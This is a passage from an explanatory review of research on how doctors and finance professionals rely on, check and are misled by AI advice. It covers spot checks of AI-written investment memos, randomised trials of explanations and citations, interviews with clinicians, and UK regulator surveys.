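A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to reject a report, but if she corrects only the errors it finds, most of the errors will remain. A clean result isn't very reassuring either, since even if 14 figures were wrong, a check of ten would miss them all more than 5% of the time. To find every error, she has to check nearly everything. After 59 checks, there is still a 15% chance that the last figure is wrong.

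The better the AI system, the less a spot check reveals:

| Wrong figures among 60 | Chance that ten checks find at least one | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 83% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 53% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.8 |

The last row may be the most realistic for simple reports. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 short memos from official filings, with about 48 to 63 claims each. Software found that the filings contradicted 1% to 2% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. People checked 200 of these contradictions and confirmed 188. The paper leaves blank the results of its human check on claims the software accepted, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

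Errors also cluster in particular memos. Memos by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made about 63 claims each, and 1.77% of those claims contradicted the filings. If the errors were independent, about two-thirds of the memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, and those averaged three errors each. Using the wrong filing can make every figure taken from it wrong, so an analyst who finds an error should next check the other figures from the same source.

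These calculations assume that she recognizes every wrong figure she checks. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, between 68% and 82% of the failures were right numbers from the wrong account. If six of the nine errors are like this and she only confirms that the digits appear in the filing, she can catch only the other three. Her chance of finding at least one error in ten checks then falls from 83% to 43%.

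She can improve on a random sample by first checking the figures her conclusion depends on and any totals that don't add up. A Codex memo on Home Depot listed quarterly sales of $39.7 billion but put sales of building materials alone at $52.8 billion, evidently a full-year figure. Checking the printed figures would not have exposed another error in that memo, because it concerned a figure the memo left out. The memo gave the growth in comparable sales as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release reports a rise of 0.8%. Luo and colleagues counted 132 such false statements in the Codex memos.

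## Trials with clinicians: what explanations and citations do to their decisions

Nobody has yet tested the claim grid or the map of filings on working analysts, but researchers have run controlled experiments in which doctors use AI advice with explanations or citations attached. The doctors work through cases with known answers, and the researchers compare their decisions with and without the aid. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each doctor a version of the advice, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the version.

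These experiments measure three outcomes that people often confuse. Stated trust is how reliable doctors rate the advice, or how willing they say they are to use it. Accuracy is the share of their final answers that are right. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose the surgeon would have chosen 20 mg, but the assistant recommends 40 mg with a citation that convinces her to switch. If 40 mg is correct, all three outcomes look good. If 20 mg is correct, she still reports high trust, and average accuracy may rise despite her new mistake because the assistant corrected several others. Only a measure of reliance would reveal her mistake. It would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

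### Trials that measured trust

In May 2026, Adams, Marx and colleagues reported a randomised trial of atomic fact-checking, which splits a treatment recommendation into single claims and links each one to a guideline. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, and trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%.

That is a large effect, but trust ratings don't measure what clinicians decide. Average trust would also rise if clinicians' trust in right and wrong recommendations increased by the same amount, so the increase is not evidence that they rely on the right ones.

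How much extra trust the method deserves depends on how many errors it catches. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reported that it detected 50% of hallucinations. If 10 of 100 claims are false and the method catches five, the remaining 95 have an error rate of about 5% instead of 10%, so clinicians have good reason to trust them more. But the five remaining false claims have passed a check, and each may come with a link to a guideline.

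Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026) also stated trust as their aim in *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*. They ran a randomised evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that cites references in its answers and shows previews of the source text.

Hussain and Lam (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, asked 32 physicians to weigh a model's predictions against evidence from clinical trials. After reading disclosures about the model's quality, the physicians rated the model as more reliable, but they were largely unable to describe the validation procedures they had just read about.

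Visible tool use has a similar appeal. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 315 cases answered by OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, with its tools switched on and off. They judged the reasoning with tools trustworthy in 84% of the cases. In one case, a woman with asthma had a racing heart. The model first considered adenosine, the standard drug, then found a guideline warning against it in asthma and chose verapamil. The preference for visible tool use is understandable because a doctor can check a step like that.

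The physicians also ranked three systems' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and report that this still happened with the tool-using system. But if all three answers were wrong, one of them still had to come first, so the ranking method itself produces some of the over-reliance they counted. The rankings also show only what physicians said they would do, since nobody treated a patient.

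Explanations can affect clinicians' accuracy much less than their trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that dermatologists trusted an AI system significantly more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its predictions. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), this kind of explanation raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

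### Two reliance rates from one study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured reliance directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook to answer questions about skin disease, and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their original answer.

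Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. To separate good reliance from bad, Chanda and colleagues used two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / all cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

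Ideally, both scores would be 100%. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored CORA would score the reverse. These physicians used judgement instead, but it failed in about a third of the cases where it mattered.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who copied it blindly would have been more accurate than the group. That physician would have appeared to be the better user in a study that reported only accuracy.

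They also show that the physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues consider the second error more dangerous. The assistant does introduce that error, but the wrong treatment is just as bad for the patient when the mistake is the doctor's own.

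In another 44 cases, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and judging from the counts, none of these ended with a right answer. The cited passages helped physicians decide whether to accept CORA's answer, but never led them to a correct answer that CORA had missed. That is perhaps unsurprising, since CORA had picked the passages for its own answer, but it limits how well a doctor can audit an assistant by reading only what it cites.

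### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues then split both rates by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted CORA's wrong advice when its citations looked unconvincing, but when a citation looked convincing, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Weak citations also did damage when CORA was right. If the citations didn't seem to support its answer, two-thirds of the physicians who had been wrong kept their wrong answers.

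The bottom row is based on 48 decisions, and one physician deciding differently would have moved either percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so there is probably a difference, but they are wide, so its size is uncertain.

It is less clear whether the citations caused the difference, because physicians were not randomly assigned to see supporting citations. They rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have judged the passages more generously. The difficulty of some questions may also have made the wrong answer plausible and left the physician unsure, with or without a citation. Chanda and colleagues call the estimates imprecise and observational.

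Relying on citations was reasonable, though. By majority vote of the physicians who rated each question, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a citation supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. Citations can mislead doctors when the cited passage concerns the right disease and drug but doesn't establish the answer, like the surgeon's trial that covered her operation but excluded patients with kidney failure.

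The accuracy gain also needs some caution. Every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, so part of the improvement could come from thinking about the question twice. The study also used under half of the original questions, only those for which CORA's search had rated its own results sufficient. The physicians had help that the surgeon lacks, since the software highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage.

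### Four kinds of explanation for a skin image

*Nature Medicine* published a study in August 2026 that compared several kinds of explanation. Its preprint, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the detailed figures. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each classified 12 photographs as showing either a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI system was right about ten of each person's 12.

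Each participant received one of four versions of the advice, chosen at random. One gave only a prediction and the system's confidence in it. The others added a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much each version changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Version | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
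|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The gains and the losses grow together down the table. This is what one would expect if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them recognize its mistakes. The written explanation did best overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If a is the share of right predictions, the two effects cancel when

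4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a), so a = 0.58

If the effects stay the same as the error rate changes, a written explanation would look helpful on average with any system that is right more than about 58% of the time, even if readers learned nothing about when to doubt it. The evidence that written explanations did more harm than bare predictions when the AI was wrong is moderate (p = 0.035).

Lay people also found the written explanations persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. In one case the system mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The language model had to explain that prediction, and its explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. This was true, so it looked like evidence of melanoma. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how a doctor may then have to find out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of a diagnosis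 they already believe.

### Physicians who had few right answers to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of skin diseases and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, and wrong advice made almost no difference. According to the published abstract, which Stanford University lists, experienced physicians were resilient and benefited whether or not the AI was accurate.

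Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, so they catch bad explanations. On these images, however, physicians' first choice without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

Because baseline accuracy on the images with wrong predictions was only 11.5%, wrong advice could have lowered it by at most 11.5 points, about half the drop among lay people given written explanations. Each physician saw an average of 2.5 such images, so the baseline amounts to 0.29 right answers per physician, or about 11 for each of the four versions of the advice. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, even though she has deferred completely.

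Xu and colleagues tried to rule out task difficulty as the explanation by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise protects against deference, but one measure used in the comparison is also affected by how difficult people find the task. It classes people as deferential if all their right answers came on images where the AI was right. Someone who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the other images would also count as deferential, so less skilled people will look more deferential even if they don't rely on the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had lower accuracy to begin with.

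The physicians' results are better evidence of the opposite failure, giving too little weight to correct suggestions. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the images, but physicians using it ranked the right answer first only about 33% of the time and included it among their three choices about 60% of the time. They must therefore have ranked many correct suggestions second or third and left others off their lists.

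It is also unclear which version of the advice helped physicians most. Zewe reports that they performed best with only a prediction. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports gains of 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a written explanation, but adds that the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which would help them decide when to ask a colleague.

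### Advice before or after the doctor's own answer

The study also varied when participants saw the advice. Some committed to an answer before seeing it. Others saw it straight away, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

The preprint's summary reports that showing AI advice first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that the first diagnosis a person sees pulls later judgements towards it. The data fit the weaker claim better. By the second round, accuracy was about the same for both orders among lay people and among physicians. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher when the advice came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians, 19 points with written explanations,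 relies on the flawed measure of deference.

Research on older diagnostic software seems to favour the opposite order. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite work in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped. Both findings could be true if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. Late advice can help too. CORA's physicians saw its answer only after giving their own and still improved by almost 12 points.

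### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions, either without AI or with output from GPT-4. That output took one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

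The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's errors.

Their figures on how often radiologists followed wrong advice only partly support this. With the list, radiologists gave the AI's wrong first choice as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, they did so in 30.4%. But with the bare diagnosis the figures were 25.0% and 30.6%, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have protected radiologists any better than no explanation. The 30.4% also comes from only four patients, because GPT-4 was right about the other 16.

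Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the patients when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found an advantage. But when they looked only at patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. This comparison is inconclusive because it leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

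The trial didn't record what each radiologist would have answered alone, so it can't yield the two reliance rates. A radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have followed it or made the same mistake independently.

### Advice with planted errors

Real systems make few mistakes in a small trial, so some researchers deliberately insert errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70%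 of the physicians in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

The group given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

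Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but their design can't separate the harm done by flawed advice from the absence of sound advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own might get it right with sound advice and still miss it with flawed advice. Her case would widen the gap between the groups even though the flawed advice didn't make her decision worse. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the 14 points was harm. Whatever the cause, physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given sound advice, even after 20 hours of training.

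### A traffic light beside the answer

The same researchers, Qazi, Ali and colleagues, then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also received two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a rating for each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements from three language models from different families.

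The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit is likely real but could be small. Because the physicians saw both cues together, Qazi and colleagues can't attribute the gain to the traffic light alone. They also can't tell from a higher average score whether a red light sometimes made physicians reject correct advice.

Planted errors may also make the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The three other models can probably spot an error that a researcher wrote into ChatGPT's answer, since they would not have made it. But if ChatGPT recommends an outdated dose because the old guideline is common online, the other models may have learned the same dose, and the light could turn green despite the error.

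Still, learning that other systems disagree with the 40 mg gives the surgeon a reason to look up the dose. Unlike an explanation, this kind of help doesn't require her to judge the reasoning behind the recommendation.

### Why the results clash

| Study | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Skin questions, multiple choice | 12.5% | Own answers before advice | +11.8 |
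| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Mole or melanoma | 17% | Own answers without AI | +6.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Skin diseases, free text | About 21% | Own answers without AI | +21.5 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Scans, free text | 20% to 35% | Group without AI | +2.5 to +12.2 |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | Six written cases | 50% | Group with sound AI advice | −14.0 |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 | Six written cases | 50% | Group without cues | +7.6 |

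The error rate alone could turn a benefit into a loss. Take the physicians in the CORA study, with their unaided accuracy of 70.8% and their two reliance rates, and suppose that half of the advice is wrong, regardless of which questions they can answer themselves. Then

answers corrected = 29.2% × 0.5 × 0.643 = 9.4%

answers spoiled = 70.8% × 0.5 × 0.354 = 12.5%

Accuracy would fall by about three points instead of rising by almost twelve, even though the physicians treated right and wrong advice exactly as before. So the positive result for CORA and the negative one from Pakistan don't necessarily mean that physicians behaved differently.

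Clinicians would probably also behave differently in practice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that when AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss the few that occur. A half-hour experiment can't show this. A surgeon whose AI assistant has been right for three months may check its answers less carefully than a physician on the twelfth question of a trial, so clinicians could be more likely to accept wrong advice in a hospital than in any of these studies.

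Wrong suggestions can reduce accuracy more in some tasks than in others. With two options, anyone who follows wrong advice gets the wrong answer, including people who would otherwise have been right. When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, a wrong suggestion often replaces another wrong guess. This effect is hard to separate from that of expertise, because in the study by Xu and colleagues the lay people had the two-option task and the physicians had the open one. Dermatologists, radiologists and primary care doctors also differ in how much they know about their cases, and on her kidney question the surgeon may be closer to the primary care doctors than to the other two groups.

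Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately. Both right and wrong answers would come with a source that only matches the topic, a source that contradicts them, or no source. Right answers could also come with a source that supports them. The trial would show whether a convincing citation causes doctors to give up right answers.

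A trial comparing wrong answers presented with a source that matches the topic, with a source that contradicts the answer, or with no source would need far more decisions, or far more planted errors, than the studies so far. In the CORA study, the physician was right and the assistant wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions. At that rate, getting 100 such decisions for each of the three presentations would take about 4,600 decisions, or nearly 290 physicians answering 16 questions each.

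## Interviews and surveys: what clinicians and finance professionals say they need

The trials recorded what doctors decided, but seldom what they wanted from an explanation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units what they wanted, in online interviews between February and July 2024. The interviews were about software that raises an alarm when it predicts that, within the next eight hours, a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning score, a points system for spotting patients who are getting worse.

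Seven of the 14 talked about when an explanation is needed at all. They mostly wanted one for complicated patients and difficult diagnoses, and saw less use for one when software merely suggests moving someone to another bed. Ten wanted explanations to point to something they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. Nine wanted the patient's history included, seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the system was. (These are counts of people who raised a point, so the others may well have agreed.)

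One senior doctor trusted such a tool to list which patients to see first, but said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use." The surgeon with the blood thinner question is asking her assistant for a dose.

### Two explanations of one alarm

The researchers then showed the clinicians two patients. The system had correctly predicted that both patients would get worse, and two explanation methods had each listed three main reasons for each prediction. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm first, while the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the relevant sign but ranked it differently.

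Such conflicts can arise without a mistake in either method, as the credit example showed. The clinicians were mostly untroubled because they did not plan to rely on either list. If an alarm sounded, they would go to the bedside and examine the patient anyway. A senior nurse would take the alarm seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

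That is sensible for an alarm, because a nurse who doubts it can measure the patient's blood pressure again. It would be risky for a dose, because the surgeon can't find the right dose by examining her patient. Every alarm in the scenarios was correct, so the study can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false one.

The clinicians used explanations to compare the system's reasons with their own. Twelve said agreement with their own view of a patient builds trust, and one doctor preferred one of the methods because it fitted "my ground truth". But an explanation can match a doctor's view and still be wrong about what the model used. Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret. Another senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink, which is the right response when the explanation is sound. In the CORA trial, though, physicians often gave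 up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once staff have learned to trust its predictions. This is closer to a forecast than a finding, because none of the 14 participants could describe how their need for explanations had changed over months of using an AI tool. Eleven had used decision software, but none of it was AI-driven, and the other three still charted observations on paper.

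### Responsible for an answer they cannot question

A doctor who can't question an AI system may still have to answer for its mistakes. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) call clinicians in this position "liability sinks", a term they take from earlier work. A surgeon who follows the system's advice and prescribes the wrong dose, for example, may be blamed even if nothing on her screen would have let her discover the error. Researchers have argued that this risk exists, but the study did not measure how often clinicians are blamed.

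One possible remedy is AICare, a system that several hospitals use. It charts a patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it, and the clinician can open each factor to see the underlying measurements. A language model adds a written recommendation. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used both AICare and a baseline. With AICare they reported less mental effort (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same.

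This is a mixed result for a clinician who is liable for her diagnosis. She feels surer of it but isn't measurably more likely to be right. However, a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, and she can at least open the evidence and check it.

### How finance professionals rank explanations

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between April and November 2025. Twelve worked at banks, five at AI vendors, two at consultancies and one at an electronic money company. Only four were analysts. Most of the others built AI systems, ran AI projects or held leadership jobs, so the sample represents people who introduce AI better than those who have to defend a figure it produced. The sample also leans towards Europe, where the rules are stricter.

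Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and then explained the order. The researchers used the ranking to get people talking, so the paper reports a pattern in their reasons and gives no tallies.

The participants treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. A bank strategist said that a client who got an inaccurate answer "would never use the tool again". Cost and speed mattered mainly as limits on what a firm could build. Ease of understanding ranked between these two pairs, because it determined whether anyone would use a system that was already accurate and compliant.

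However, a low rank is hard to interpret. Some people placed compliance low because they took it for granted, and one put it last because her prototype already restricted the information it provided. The categories also overlap. A participant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not be approved, so someone who ranks compliance first may want explanations very much, but to satisfy the regulator. An executive at an AI vendor, who described the regime he worked under as weak, said he didn't "really get the questions."

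The participants described accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding as three things that a system needs at once. Evite and colleagues call this combination a trilemma, which usually means that one can have only two of the three, but the interviews don't establish that having all three is impossible.

Whether people understood an explanation depended on their background. A developer at one bank showed business staff the output of SHAP, the program that divides a prediction among its inputs, and they could not follow it. They were used to regression coefficients, which give one fixed effect per input. So he sorted the inputs by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect. His colleagues could then discuss the model, but they relied on him to have sorted the inputs correctly. Another participant described using language models to translate SHAP's scores into text, and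 a third insisted on constant manual checking of such text. That caution seems justified, since the language model discussed earlier reversed the direction of three out of four credit factors.

For assistants that answer questions from documents, people meant something different by accuracy. One project manager wanted a correct answer, but he also wanted to be sure that it "really, really comes from the source".

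### What British firms report about their own understanding

Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), two of Britain's financial regulators, have surveyed firms about AI roughly every two years since 2019. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms. Among those using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. Understanding was partial mainly because outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses.

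About 72 of the 118 firms used at least one explainability method, but only about 34 claimed complete understanding. A bank can use such a method to learn which inputs raised an applicant's risk score and still not know how its supplier built the model.

The next edition was voluntary and closed on 31 July 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The regulators published the results on 26 October. The table combines figures from the 2024 report with those in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

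| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of highly material AI systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |

Highly material systems are those that firms consider most important to their business. The 2026 figures, taken together, show that a third-party system was about 1.8 times as likely to be highly material as an in-house one.

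Firms understand these external systems less well than their own. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). About a third (34%) said limited transparency into external systems was a major constraint on using them.

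The two editions aren't strictly comparable, because the questions and the mix of firms changed, and most of the detailed 2026 results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The 53% also reflects large firms more than small ones, since the top ten respondents accounted for 62% of all the highly material systems. The published accounts of the new results have no direct equivalent of the 2024 question about partial and complete understanding, so it is unclear whether understanding has improved, though the growing share of important systems from outside suppliers suggests that it has not.

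### What slows approval inside a bank

Before a bank uses a model, a separate risk team usually has to validate it, checking that it is fit for its purpose. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was slowing the adoption of AI, with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers, and published a summary in February 2026. Participants said that risk teams' caution may delay new systems. They suggested that the teams are cautious because few people have the skills to assess AI and because firms want to be able to demonstrate full compliance. They disagreed about whether this much caution was right. Negotiations with outside suppliers also took longer because some suppliers did not know what regulated firms have to comply with.

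Several participants said the traditional method of validation could not continue in its current form. Validators have normally tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which works for a formula with ten coefficients but not for a language model. Several wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring results and limiting what a system may do.

Even a single answer is difficult to trace through a model, which supports the first part of their argument. But firms would need to do the monitoring, and in the 2026 survey only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Some firms may therefore be giving up the old safeguard before they have the new one. The participants also worked for firms that would gain from faster approval.

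### What each profession has to justify

| | Clinician | Finance professional |
|---|---|---|
| What needs justifying | One patient's treatment | A figure, a decision about a customer, or the system itself |
| To whom | The patient and colleagues | Clients, internal reviewers and regulators |
| Time available | Often minutes | From one phone call to several days |
| Check outside the AI system | The patient's condition, tests and guidelines | Filings, account records and internal rules |

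Clinicians have to persuade one another as well as their patients. A junior doctor in the Australian study expected AI predictions to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A team could then use an unexplained number to win an argument against the nurse who knows the patient best.

In finance, the time available varies greatly by job. One of the people Evite and colleagues interviewed said that financial crime investigators have one to three days to clear a case. Another said nobody in customer service would use a tool that took an hour. Developers testing a system could start a run in the evening and read the results the next morning.

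The two professions therefore need different kinds of record. An intensive care nurse needs something to read at a glance beside the patient. A bank also needs a file that will make sense months later to a reviewer, who may have to reconstruct the decision after the supplier has changed the model. The law firm RPC notes in *AI in financial services* that senior managers must be able to show evidence of understanding and control, which is difficult when nobody can explain the model.

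### Drugs, instruments and colleagues

Experts already rely on many things they can't inspect. The surgeon prescribes drugs without having seen the trial data, trusts a creatinine result without examining the laboratory's machine, and follows the advice of a kidney specialist whose thoughts she can't read. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a related point about finance in a November 2026 speech. According to Legal 500's summary, he said that neither delegating decisions nor the risk that whoever receives the task has different aims is new.

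The usual reply is that these sources have other safeguards. Regulators require drugs to be tested in trials before they are sold, laboratories calibrate their machines against samples with known values, and specialists can lose their reputation and licence. The Australian clinicians wanted similar things from AI. Nine of the 14 mentioned evidence that a tool works, and one doctor said they would have to trust a tool sooner if it was proven to outperform clinicians in a similar hospital. Eleven said their trust would depend on repeated use and good results. None of this requires seeing inside the model, so opacity alone is not a good reason to reject an AI system.

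It is harder to tell whether an AI assistant has those safeguards. Staff soon learn how reliable an alarm is, because they know within hours whether the patient got worse, but advice about doses takes longer to judge. Suppose that 2% of patients bleed seriously on the right dose of a blood thinner and 4% on the wrong one. A surgeon who gave 50 patients the wrong dose would expect two serious bleeds instead of one, and would have a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of seeing none. She could not tell from her own experience that the assistant was wrong. Doctors rely on large trials rather than their own impressions to judge the drug itself for the same reason, and an assistant needs to be tested that way too.

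The kidney specialist shares responsibility for the advice she gives, but it is also less clear who answers for an AI system. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services* describes views on accountability in a 2026 global study as fragmented across industry, AI vendors and regulators. A bank's contract with an AI vendor may let it recover some money after a failure, but the contract doesn't help an employee notice the failure in time.

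The comparison with drugs is also limited in finance because some decisions need a reason for the individual case, however good the model's track record. A doctor can justify a drug by its average results, since nobody can say in advance which patients it will help. But a lender can't answer a rejected applicant by saying that its model is right 95% of the time, because she will want to know why she was rejected.

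### What people say and what they do

Interviews are good for finding obstacles that an experiment would miss. Measuring a model's accuracy would not have shown that the bank's business staff could not read the SHAP charts. But people tend to talk about what went well enough to discuss, and Evite and colleagues warn that their interviews may under-represent silent failures such as abandoned projects.

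People are less reliable when they predict their own behaviour. The Australian clinicians expected junior staff to need explanations most and experienced staff to use them less. When Zhu and colleagues recorded clinicians using AICare, the senior ones examined the underlying data more actively and challenged the system's logic, while the junior ones interacted with the system less and used it to organize their analysis. Both could be true, since junior doctors may need explanations more but question them less. But a hospital that relied only on the interviews might remove the evidence display for senior clinicians, who are the most likely to catch an error with it.

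Impressions of quality are only partly reliable too. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants with different levels of medical expertise scored and ranked models' analyses of nine clinical cases. They rated models with higher medical benchmark scores as more capable, but the ratings rose more and more slowly as benchmark scores increased. Doctors may therefore find it easier to tell a poor model from a good one than a good one from a better one. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks reward skills that matter little in practice.

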